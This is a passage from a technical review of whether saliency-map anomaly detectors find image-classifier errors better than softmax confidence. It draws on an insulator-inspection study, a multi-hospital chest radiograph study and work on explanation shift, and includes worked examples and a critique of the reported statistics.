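| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 8.5 ± 8.1 | 19.3% ± 20.7 | 0.48 ± 0.37 | 0.33 ± 0.35 | 0.37 ± 0.24 |
| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 6.4 ± 6.5 | 11.1% ± 8.4 | 0.56 ± 0.25 | 0.24 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.21 |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 9.9 ± 8.5 | 14.7% ± 11.4 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.50 ± 0.19 |
| MobileNetV3, broken | 7.3 ± 3.7 | 15.5% ± 9.7 | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.44 ± 0.37 | 0.36 ± 0.18 |

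On average over the four rows, accuracy rose by 8 points and the operator reviewed 15% of the images. The detector caught about a third of the errors, and a little more than half of its flags were correct.

Accuracy here means the share of correct labels among the images that the classifier assigned to one fault class. Accuracy across the whole collection would improve much less. If the 70/30 split was even across classes, EfficientNet-B0 labelled about 1,085 of some 5,130 held-out shells as flashover or broken. With the gains and review shares in the table, reviewing about 180 of these shells would correct about 85 labels. That would raise overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from about 91% to 93%, by reviewing 3.5% of all the images.

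The results vary widely between folds. For the flashover class with EfficientNet-B0, the standard deviation of the share of images reviewed is larger than its mean. An operator who planned to review 19% of the images could have had almost none to review in one batch and half of them in the next. This spread comes partly from the small number of error maps, and probably also from the sensitivity of F0.1 to a single unusual map.

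#### The 2023 pilot

The 2023 version of the system gave similar figures. Floreale and colleagues used CartoonX maps of shells that MobileNetV3 had classified as broken. Expert review of 19.5% of the images raised the accuracy from 89.2% to 94.9%.

The paper also reports that 36% of the reviewed images were misclassified. By the identity, accuracy should have risen by 19.5% × 0.36 = 7.0 points, but the reported gain is 5.7 points. The figures would agree if only 29% of the reviewed images were wrong, or if the experts failed to correct some of the errors. Whether the rate was 36% or 29%, the detector did far better than random review, which would have found errors in 10.8% of the images.

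### The comparison with the faithfulness metric

Floreale and colleagues compared Deep SAD with one other automatic check on explanations, the faithfulness metric from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020). This metric tests whether a map correctly shows which parts of the image the classifier relied on by hiding parts of the image. If the map is right, hiding regions with high map values should lower the class score a lot, and hiding regions with low values should hardly change it.

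The calculation takes many random sets S of image regions, all of the same size. For each set it records two numbers: the sum of the map values in S, and the drop in the class score when the regions in S are replaced by a fixed baseline value. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers over all the sets:

faithfulness = corr( Σ map values in S, f(x) − f(x with S hidden) )

Suppose an image has four regions with map values of 4, 1, 0 and 0, and hiding them one at a time lowers the score by 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The correlation between the map values and the drops is 0.96, so the map is faithful. If the drops were 0.5, 1, 3 and −0.5 instead, the correlation would be −0.24, because the region that mattered most has a map value of zero.

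In the insulator study, the researchers divided each image into 16 by 16 blocks, set a random 20% of them to zero, and repeated this 10,000 times per image. So many repetitions make the estimate stable, but the classifier has to process 10,000 altered copies of every image. They treated low faithfulness as the sign of an error and chose the threshold by the same F0.1 procedure.

| Classifier and predicted class | Accuracy gain (points) | Share reviewed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
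|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 9.2 ± 17.8 | 11.6% ± 19.2 | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.35 ± 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 12.9 ± 17.6 | 45.3% ± 41.6 | 0.16 ± 0.23 | 0.38 ± 0.52 | 0.22 ± 0.31 |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 26.2 ± 6.7 | 92.5% ± 10.7 | 0.29 ± 0.11 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.13 |
| MobileNetV3, broken | 12.1 ± 11.1 | 32.3% ± 25.0 | 0.25 ± 0.23 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.32 ± 0.30 |

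The faithfulness metric led to a larger gain in accuracy than Deep SAD in all four cases, but in three of them it sent the operator two to six times as many images. In the fourth, the flashover class with EfficientNet-B0, it gained slightly more from fewer reviews. Its results there varied widely across the five folds, with no gain in two and 45% of the images sent for review in another.

The faithfulness metric flagged 92% of the images for MobileNetV3 flashover because the F-beta procedure flags most images when a score carries little information about errors. Faithfulness can be expected to carry little, since it measures how well the map reflects the classifier's behaviour, not whether the prediction is true. If the classifier mistakes a stain for flashover and the map covers the stain, hiding the stain lowers the flashover score, so the map is faithful even though the prediction is wrong.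 Bhatt and colleagues proposed the metric for choosing between explanation methods, so beating it at finding errors is a modest achievement.

The result might also change with another definition of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a family of such measures, most of which average an assessment over the altered images instead of computing a correlation. Bhatt and colleagues mention the average of the training images as an alternative baseline value, and setting blocks to zero may disturb the classifier in ways that have little to do with the evidence the blocks hide.

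### How far the results hold up

#### Against random review and reviewing everything

A useful detector should have a precision above the error rate and a higher F1 than an operator who reviews everything. That operator's F1 is 2e/(1 + e), where e is the error rate.

| Classifier and predicted class | Error rate | Precision of Deep SAD | F1 of Deep SAD | F1 of reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
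| EfficientNet-B0, flashover | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet-B0, broken | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| MobileNetV3, flashover | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| MobileNetV3, broken | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The detector has good precision, finding two to four times as many errors per review as random picking would. This is the best evidence in the study that wrong predictions tend to have unusual saliency maps. In the first row, however, its F1 score is no higher than reviewing everything would give, and in the last row it is only a little higher.

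The two comparisons disagree because the researchers tuned the threshold for F0.1 and then reported F1. A detector tuned to flag few images has low recall by design, which lowers its F1. F1 also doesn't measure how many correct predictions the operator is spared from checking, and saving that work is the purpose of the system. Precision at a stated share of images reviewed is more informative.

#### The F1 comparison

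Floreale and colleagues conclude that Deep SAD outperforms the faithfulness metric because its F1 is higher in all four cases. The differences are 0.02, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04, all smaller than the standard deviation between folds. The largest, for broken shells with EfficientNet-B0, is also slightly smaller than its standard error (about 0.17, if the two methods' results are treated as independent). Comparing the methods fold by fold might show a more consistent advantage, but the paper reports only the averages.

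As in the CartoonX test, some of the average F1 scores are too high for the precision and recall in their rows. An average F1 score cannot exceed the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. For MobileNetV3 flashover, that limit is 0.44, but the reported value is 0.50. For EfficientNet-B0 broken, the limit is 0.34 and the reported value is 0.37.

The cause may again be that the averages leave out folds in which F1 was undefined. Forman and Scholz warn in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that leaving them out inflates the average. In one of their examples, a text classifier made no positive predictions in one of four folds, and its average F1 was 67% with that fold counted as zero and 89% without it. If the same happened in one of the five folds for MobileNetV3 flashover, counting it as zero would lower Deep SAD's F1 from 0.50 to 0.40, below the faithfulness metric's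 0.44. The correction would also lower the faithfulness metric's F1 on EfficientNet-B0 flashover, which at 0.35 is above the limit of 0.26.

Forman and Scholz recommend summing the counts over all folds and calculating F1 once from the totals. This gives small folds less weight and keeps F1 defined as long as there are some errors.

#### A gain larger than the error rate

The faithfulness metric's 26-point gain on MobileNetV3 flashover looks impossible at first, because only 16.1% of these predictions were wrong on the held-out images. Even a perfect review of every image could gain at most 16.1 points.

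Yet the figures in that row are consistent. Reviewing 92.5% of the images at a precision of 0.29 gives a gain of 27 points, close to the reported 26. Since the metric caught 97% of the errors, the average error rate in the five test folds must have been about 27%. The average would have been 16.1% if the folds had been equal in size and had together covered all the held-out images.

Differences in fold size could explain the discrepancy, because a small fold with many errors counts as much in the average as a large fold with few. The fold of 49 images fits this explanation. It has about a third of the expected number of images and an error rate of 33%, compared with 23% for its class. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy, so a mistake in one of the figures is also possible.

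The same problem would affect the results for Deep SAD, which used the same folds. Multiplying each class's error rate on all the held-out images by Deep SAD's average recall gives gains of 7.7, 3.2, 5.3 and 7.7 points, which average 6 points instead of the reported 8. This correction is rough because recall is also an average over uneven folds, but 6 points is probably closer to what an operator would see on the whole collection. The detector's advantage over random review would also shrink. With an error rate of 27%, its precision of 0.64 on MobileNetV3 flashover is 2.4 times that of random picking instead of 4 times.

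#### Perfect reviewers and the missing baseline

All the accuracy gains depend on the operator relabeling every flagged image correctly. Nobody reviewed the images for the 2025 study; the researchers used the dataset's labels to calculate what a perfect operator would have achieved. Some of the images would be hard for anyone to label. Floreale and colleagues write that it is difficult to tell whether the marks on the stained shell in the 133 by 133 pixel image come from flashover. Unclear images seem likely to be more common among the flagged ones, in which case the real gain would be lower.

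The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, the classifier's own confidence. An operator could review the 15% of fault predictions with the lowest class probability, without needing saliency maps, a second network or five hours of training. The insulator study doesn't report how well this works, so its gain of 6 to 8 points can't be credited to the maps until someone tests this baseline on the same folds.

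## Testing whether the maps add anything to the classifier's confidence

Training a second model on explanation maps is worthwhile only if the maps reveal errors that the classifier's confidence misses. The chest radiograph study tested this at three sites, and its measure of the maps added almost nothing to confidence.

### Why confidence is hard to beat

Most classifiers turn their class scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

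pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

If the classifier's scores for flashover, healthy and broken are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. If the scores are 2, 1.8 and 0, the top probability is only 51%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used this top probability to detect errors.

They also warn that the probability is misleading on its own, because a network can assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Predictions with a probability of 95% may be right much less than 95% of the time. Ranking predictions by probability can still work well, since it only requires wrong predictions to usually have lower probabilities than correct ones.

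More elaborate confidence scores have seldom outperformed the softmax baseline. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced ones did so consistently. According to Chapagai and colleagues, a large 2026 evaluation by Steinmetz and colleagues reached the same conclusion for biomedical images under realistic distribution shifts.

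In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a check that seems as reasonable as looking at a saliency map. They altered each image slightly in six ways, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it, and measured how much the prediction changed. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, this consistency score had an average failure-detection AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the top probability. The consistency score was worse than the top probability in all 16 combinations and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

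Their results also show that the choice of confidence score matters. The margin between the two highest class scores did about as well as the top probability, at 0.874, but the energy score, which combines all the class scores into one number, reached only 0.784. A map-based score that beat the energy score might still be worse than the top probability. Averaging the probabilities over shifted and mirrored copies of the image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on one group of networks but made no difference on another.

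### When a second score can help

An anomaly score computed from saliency maps can find many errors and still add no information beyond the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with high confidence, of which 10 are wrong, and 100 with low confidence, of which 40 are wrong. If the anomaly detector flags exactly the 100 low-confidence predictions, it catches 40 of the 50 errors, and its precision is 40%, compared with an overall error rate of 25%. But an operator could have picked the same images using only the classifier's probabilities.

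The maps add information to the classifier's confidence only if the detector can separate right from wrong predictions that have the same confidence. Kalita and Singh prove a version of this condition for their own score. If the changes in the class scores are unrelated to correctness once the original class scores are known, combining the changes with the original scores cannot rank errors better than the best score computed from the original scores alone. The same argument applies to saliency maps.

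They then checked the condition directly by comparing images with similar margins. Among these, the size of the change in the class scores predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. Consistency did help when something had distorted the classifier's confidence. It separated images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool the network from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability. It also helped on images with added noise, though a combination tuned on some kinds of image damage did not carry over to others.

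A classifier's confidence could also be unreliable at a new hospital, where the scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. Explanation maps would be most likely to add useful information to the confidence score in that setting.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows how reliable the remaining predictions are if the least confident ones go to a person. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* defines its two axes for a confidence threshold τ and n predictions:

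coverage = (predictions with confidence ≥ τ) / n

selective risk = (wrong predictions with confidence ≥ τ) / (predictions with confidence ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of predictions that the system keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, the software sorts the predictions from most to least confident and calculates the risk after each one. Suppose five sorted predictions are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

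| Predictions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| Selective risk with both errors last | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the risks in one row, and lower is better. It is 0.20 for the actual order and 0.13 for the best possible order. A random order would give 0.40 on average, which is the error rate. The area therefore depends heavily on how many predictions are wrong, so it is suitable for comparing two scores on the same predictions but not for comparing one score across two hospitals.

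The curve is computed from the true labels over every threshold, so it doesn't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would have worked. Choosing a threshold for a new site can be a separate problem.

### How the chest radiograph study worked

Chapagai and colleagues trained their convolutional network and vision transformer on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the US. They tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from that hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier made 303,768 decisions, each about one possible finding on one radiograph.

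The NIH labels were mined automatically from the text of radiology reports and contain mistakes. Groups of three or five radiologists agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels.

The classifiers ranked patients well at the new sites, but their thresholds transferred badly. The convolutional network detected 42% of edema cases at the training hospital but less than 1% at Stanford. Each classifier therefore made a different mix of errors at each site, and a warning on individual cases would have been valuable.

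#### The measure of confidence

The main confidence score is the decision margin, the distance between the classifier's probability p for a finding and the threshold t for calling it present:

m = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(t / (1 − t))

The classifier reports the finding (a positive call) when the margin is positive. For example, p = 0.6 and t = 0.3 give a margin of about 1.25. A margin near zero means low confidence. As a second score, the researchers ran each classifier on the radiograph and its mirror image and measured how closely the two probabilities agreed.

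#### Anatomical enrichment

The researchers reduced each map to one number, its anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

Suppose the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's total. The enrichment is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map always has an enrichment of 1, and the highest possible value in this image is 2. Without the division, the same classifier behaviour could give different values at hospitals that frame the chest differently.

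A segmentation network outlined the lungs and heart on each radiograph, and the researchers drew the chest region around them, leaving a small margin. This region contained, on average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, depending on the site.

Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues hypothesized that the maps for a given finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that correct positive calls would have higher enrichment than wrong ones, and that adding enrichment to confidence would improve error detection at new hospitals.

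To test the last hypothesis, they fitted two logistic models that estimate whether a decision is correct. One used the margin and the mirror-image agreement, and the other also used enrichment. They fitted both on half of the NIH test patients, then applied them unchanged to the other half and to the external sites. The external test matches the situation of a hospital that installs such a detector without collecting its own labels.

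### Results for positive calls

The table gives the failure-detection AUROC of the margin alone and of enrichment alone, then the change in AUROC from adding enrichment to the combined confidence model.

| Classifier and site | Positive calls (share wrong) | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 9,296 (64%) | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
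| Convolutional, Stanford | 480 (47%) | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 1,160 (57%) | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| Transformer, NIH | 9,603 (65%) | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| Transformer, Stanford | 679 (49%) | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 1,502 (63%) | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

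Enrichment was close to chance in all rows but the third, and the margin outperformed it in every row. The largest gain from adding enrichment was about 0.005, and the intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

The margin modestly predicted which calls were wrong. In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's positive calls were wrong. The share was 42% among the half with the largest margins and 50% among the half with the highest enrichment. A radiologist who reviewed the 580 calls with the smallest margins would have found about 412 errors, compared with 364 among the 580 with the lowest enrichment and 328 among 580 picked at random. Enrichment therefore improved on random selection at this site, but by less than half as much as the margin did.

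#### The reversal between hospitals

In Hanoi, the convolutional network's enrichment was informative when used alone, but adding it to the confidence model made error detection worse because the model had learned the wrong sign for it. At the training hospital, among calls with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the model gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, calls with more concentrated maps were right more often, and refitting the model on Hanoi data changed the weight to +0.348.

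The relation was very weak at the training hospital and clear in Hanoi, and a small negative weight caused the damage. The AUROC of enrichment also rose with LIME maps (from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi) and SHAP maps (from 0.454 to 0.556), so the change doesn't come from a defect in Grad-CAM.

Much of it probably comes from the mix of findings, because some findings produce more concentrated maps than others. At NIH, the median enrichment of the convolutional network's positive calls was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. Combining two findings can create a relation that exists for neither alone. Suppose every map for finding A has an enrichment of 1.9, every map for finding B has 1.4, and a classifier makes 100 positive calls for each.

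| | Correct calls for A | Correct calls for B | AUROC within each finding | AUROC for all calls together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Second hospital | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Within each finding, enrichment is the same for correct and incorrect calls, so it doesn't help identify errors. When the findings are pooled, enrichment seems to predict errors at one hospital and correct calls at the other, but only because the classifier is better at a different finding at each hospital.

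The real data fit this account. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the test separately for each finding and site with enough calls. For the convolutional network, enrichment did better than chance in 3 of 20 groups, and the margin did so in 14. For the transformer, enrichment did better than chance in none of the 23 groups, and the margin did so in 18. Training a separate detector for each class, as the insulator system does, would avoid mixing findings, but it would not make enrichment useful here because enrichment had so little information within most findings.

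Refitting with local labels did not help much either. After refitting in Hanoi, adding enrichment changed the convolutional network's AUROC by +0.009, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.024. The confidence model also did worse after the move from NIH to Hanoi, though the loss was smaller. The combination of margin and mirror-image agreement fitted at NIH reached only 0.669 in Hanoi, while the margin alone reached 0.685, so a hospital that can't collect labels may do best with the margin alone.

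### Why wrong calls have plausible maps

Enrichment provided information that the margin did not, but that information had little to do with correctness. For positive calls, the rank correlation between enrichment and the margin was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction, so overlap with the margin does not explain the result. Some overlap would be natural on a network with average pooling, where the full map sums to the class score minus a constant, but enrichment also depends on where the evidence lies.

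Chapagai and colleagues attribute this to confident false positives, whose evidence also lies in the chest, such as a shadow that resembles a mass. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's maps for positive calls had an enrichment below 1, so the measure had almost no calls to detect with evidence in a corner or on a printed marker.

A map can highlight an area inside the chest and still miss the abnormality. On the Stanford benchmark, Grad-CAM peaks fell inside the radiologists' outlines much less often than other radiologists' marks did. The gap depended on the finding and the hospital. The convolutional network's peak hit 96% of the marked enlarged hearts at NIH but 5% of the marked pleural thickening in Hanoi. Across all marked findings, its peak hit 49% at NIH, 54% at Stanford and 33% in Hanoi, while the transformer's hit 19%, 37% and 22%, respectively.

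A recent audit of vision-language models suggests another reason why maps can look plausible. According to The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, researchers in Hyderabad compared the heatmaps of four such models with regions that radiologists marked. The heatmaps became less accurate when the researchers withheld the diagnosis. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, said the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. A Russian report on the audit, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), adds that on typical cases the heatmaps were no more accurate than templates of where each abnormality usually appears. If a heatmap mainly shows where the diagnosed disease usually lies, it will look reasonable even when the diagnosis is wrong. These models differ from the chest study's classifiers, so the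 audit supports the explanation only indirectly.

The choice of explanation method also affects which maps look plausible. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP gave similar enrichment values, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 depending on the site, but LIME agreed with them much less (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62) and poorly with Grad-CAM (0.08 to 0.22), but all three methods gave enrichment values near chance for its positive calls.

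### The exception for missed findings

When a classifier makes no positive call, the possible error is a missed finding. For these negative calls, the convolutional network's enrichment was informative, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. Its maps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for findings that were truly absent. The failure-detection AUROC was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Reversing the score raises the Hanoi AUROC to 0.779.

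These are near misses, in which the disease is visible and the classifier finds evidence for it, but not enough to pass the threshold. The margin already captures most of this, because a near miss lies just below the threshold. The margin's AUROC for the same decisions was between 0.70 and 0.84. It was higher than that of reversed enrichment at every site except Stanford, where the two were practically equal (0.697 for the margin and 0.700 for reversed enrichment).

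With the model fitted at NIH, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by at most 0.008. Refitting with local labels produced larger gains:

| Classifier and site | Gain in AUROC after local refitting (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.041) |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.052 (0.028 to 0.078) |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.024 (0.018 to 0.029) |

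This is the study's best evidence that maps can add to the classifier's confidence, but Chapagai and colleagues added the refitting after their planned analysis and call it exploratory. The convolutional network's refitted models also gave enrichment weights of −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi but −0.01 at NIH, so a hospital could not have taken the right weight from the training data.

A hospital with local labels can also catch near misses more simply, by adjusting the classifier's thresholds. The thresholds from NIH were badly wrong for several findings at Stanford, and lowering them would turn many missed findings into positive calls. The researchers recommend using local labels to adjust the thresholds first, but their comparison doesn't show how much of the gain from enrichment would remain after that.

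### Detecting a change in the whole population

Explanation maps may be more useful for a different question, whether a classifier now works with a different kind of data. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define an explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a model's explanations on familiar data and on new data. They detect it with a second model:

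1. Compute the explanations for a set of familiar examples that the first model did not train on, and label them 0.
2. Compute the explanations for the new examples and label them 1.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone.
4. Measure its AUROC on examples it has not seen. A value near 0.5 means that it found no shift.

None of these steps needs the true labels of the new examples.

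The method uses Shapley values, which add up to the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction. If two predictions differ, at least one of their Shapley values must differ too. Any change in the distribution of predictions therefore changes the distribution of explanations. This isn't guaranteed with Grad-CAM, which discards negative evidence, so two images with different class scores can have the same map.

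The contributions of a model's inputs can shift while the distribution of its predictions stays the same, as an example from Mougan and colleagues shows. A model adds two inputs. In the training data the first input lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The sums have the same distribution as before, so monitoring the predictions would not detect the change, but the contributions of the two inputs have also swapped. In the version of this example in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), the true outcome is still the sum of the inputs plus noise, so the model is exactly as accurate as before, even though a detector monitoring the contributions would report a large shift.

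Explanations can also reveal a change that checks on individual input variables miss. One simulation, which used tables of numbers rather than images, kept the distribution of each variable the same but introduced a correlation of 0.2 between two of them. With 50,000 examples in each group, separate statistical tests on the two variables missed the change, while the same tests on their Shapley values detected it easily.

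The chest study tested a simpler version of this idea, that maps become less concentrated at a new hospital. Median enrichment barely changed when all the convolutional network's positive calls were pooled. When findings were analyzed separately, it fell for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and rose for none. The transformer's maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others, so the hypothesis held for only one of the two classifiers.

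The shifts were also a poor guide to accuracy. The convolutional network's average AUROC for detecting disease fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, on the eight findings that both sites label. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings, probably helped by cleaner labels, even though the maps had shifted in the same direction as at Stanford. A shift in the maps is a good reason to label a local sample and measure the error rate, but it doesn't show which predictions need review.

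### What the chest study leaves open

Enrichment measures only how much of a map lies in the chest. A map over the heart and one over the top of the left lung can have the same enrichment, although for an enlarged heart the first would be normal and the second strange. Nearly all the convolutional network's maps for positive calls concentrated on the chest, but many peaks missed the marked abnormality, so much of the useful variation may lie inside the chest. A detector such as Deep SAD, trained on whole maps for one finding at a time, could in principle learn this variation. The researchers also suggest testing the disagreement between explanation methods, which was large.

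In images of insulators, glare or a bad crop may also mislead a classifier without lowering its confidence, and a map-based detector could catch some of those errors.

However, a more flexible detector can also learn more patterns that hold only at the training site. Even one number with one weight made error detection worse in Hanoi. Deep SAD has millions of weights, and nobody has reported testing it on maps from a site it was not trained on.

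### The experiment that would decide it

Testing whether whole maps add anything to the classifier's confidence would require training a detector on the maps, as the insulator study did, and comparing it with confidence, as the chest study did. The experiment would need one classifier and two sets of labelled images, one from the site that supplied the training data and one from a new site, such as another power company or hospital.

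1. **Divide the images from the first site.** One part trains the explanation detector, a second fits the combined models and a third is for testing. None of them should contain images that trained the classifier, and all images of one patient or insulator string should stay in the same part.
2. **Choose a strong confidence score.** The researchers should compare the top probability, the margin and an average over altered copies on the second part and keep the best.
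3. **Train the explanation detector on scaled maps.** Scaling keeps it from recovering the class score, and a separate detector for each class prevents a change in the mix of classes from looking like a change in the maps.
4. **Fit three models of correctness on the second part.** One uses confidence alone, one uses the anomaly score alone and one uses both.
5. **Apply all three unchanged to the third part and to the new site.** Every model must rank the same predictions.
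6. **Refit them with a sample of labels from the new site** and test them on the remaining images there.

The main result should be the number of errors each model finds for the same number of reviews, because an operator can weigh that directly against the cost. For example, if a reviewer has time to check 150 of 1,000 images, and the combined model finds 75 errors where confidence alone finds 60, the maps add 15 corrected labels per thousand images. The researchers should decide before the test how large a gain would justify a second model.

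The anomaly score could detect errors well on its own and still add nothing to the classifier's confidence, as in the example where it flags exactly the low-confidence predictions. If the combined model finds more errors at the first site but not at the new one, the maps help only where the developer already has labels. If the gain appears at the new site only after refitting the model there, each new site would need its own labelled sample, and the hospital or power company would have to compare the detector with other uses of those labels.

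The experiment would probably need several hundred errors at each site, many more than the insulator test folds contained. At Stanford, 480 positive calls with 226 errors gave an interval about 0.025 wide for the change in AUROC. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so a fold of 49 images with 16 errors would give an interval three to four times as wide, too wide to distinguish a gain of 0.03 from no gain.

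The saliency maps would be easy to compute. On a network with average pooling, the feature maps from one ordinary run of the classifier are enough to produce saliency maps for every class. Most of the work would be labelling the images at the new site, which any operator who wants to know the classifier's error rate there has to do anyway.

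## Telling errors, shortcuts and poor maps apart

Even if confidence turns out to be better for choosing which images to review, a saliency map can still help the reviewer understand them. An unusual map can mean that the prediction is wrong, that it is right because of a shortcut, or that the explanation method misrepresented a sound decision. A wrong prediction needs a new label and a shortcut needs a developer's attention, but neither is necessary if only the map is poor.

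### Six insulator maps

Floreale and colleagues show six shells that EfficientNet-B0 classified as flashover, with the Grad-CAM map of each and its distance from the centre of the embedding.

| Example | The shell | The map | Distance | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Flashover damage | On the damaged patch | Small | Right, usual map |
| b | Healthy, with misleading colours | Unlike those of real flashover | Large | Wrong, unusual map |
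| c | Healthy, with reflected sunlight and bad framing | Unlike those of real flashover | Large | Wrong, unusual map |
| d | Flashover damage, mostly hidden by glare | On the printed ID tag | Large | Right, unusual map |
| e | Flashover damage | Over nearly the whole image | Large | Right, unusual map |
| f | Healthy, with a stain like flashover | On the stain | Small | Wrong, usual map |

A reviewer should judge the photograph before looking at the map, because a bright patch over a stain could make the stain look more like damage. For examples b and c, the reviewer can correct the label from the photograph alone. The map then helps explain the error, and a developer might respond by collecting more training pictures of healthy shells in strong sunlight.

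Examples d and e both have the right label, so the developer would not learn about the ID tag from a review form that records only labels. The form needs a separate entry for which part of the image the map highlights and whether that part is relevant to the fault.

Examples a and f would not reach the reviewer, so only a check of unflagged images would reveal the error in f.

Floreale and colleagues show another shortcut in the 2023 pilot. The classifier correctly called a shell broken, although the CartoonX explanation keeps the background and leaves out the damage. They report that some correctly classified images that were flagged involved shortcuts, but they don't say how many.

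The explanations that the classifier relied on the ID tag or the background are interpretations of where the saliency maps highlight the image. In example d, a little of the damage is still visible on the right side of the shell, so the classifier may have used that damage while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong area. The study reports no test of whether the classifier depended on the tag.

### Why the anomaly score is not enough

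The anomaly score can't distinguish errors, shortcuts and poor maps because it measures only the distance from the centre of the embedding. Suppose the embedding had two numbers instead of ten, with the centre at (0, 0). A map that highlights an ID tag (a shortcut) might land at (2, 0), a map spread over the whole image (a poor map) at (0, 2), and the map for an error caused by glare at (−2, 0). All three would have a score of 2. A developer could also look at the directions, but the Deep SAD loss does nothing to place shortcuts in one direction and poor maps in another.

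Even a better detector would not be enough, because it would receive only the map. A map that highlights the whole image could mean that the classifier responded to the shell's overall colour, or that Grad-CAM failed to locate a small patch of damage. Telling these two cases apart requires running the classifier again on an altered image.

### Hiding the highlighted region

The simplest follow-up is to hide the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes. It is also worth doing the reverse, showing the classifier only that region. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, a search method for finding important image regions, use an objective that combines the two:

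F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X)

Here U is the whole image, X is the region under test, and G is the model's response, such as the probability of the predicted class, when the model receives only the regions in brackets. G(X) measures whether X is sufficient for the prediction, and G(U) − G(U∖X) measures how far the response falls when X is removed.

The table applies this to an invented version of example d, with the ID tag as the region X.

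| What the classifier does | Whole image | Tag hidden | Only tag shown | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on the tag | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| It can use either the tag or the damage | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| It uses the damage, and the map is poor | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Hiding the tag barely changes the probability in the last two rows, so a reviewer who ran only that test would conclude that the map was poor in both cases. Showing the tag alone reveals that, in the middle row, the classifier would also label a healthy shell with such a tag as flashover.

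If a map highlights the whole image, hiding the highlighted region would leave nothing to classify, so the reviewer's software can hide one block at a time instead. If hiding a single block causes most of the drop in the classifier's score, the evidence was concentrated there and the map was poor. If hiding each block causes a small drop, the classifier probably used the whole image, although this can also happen when several blocks contain the same evidence.

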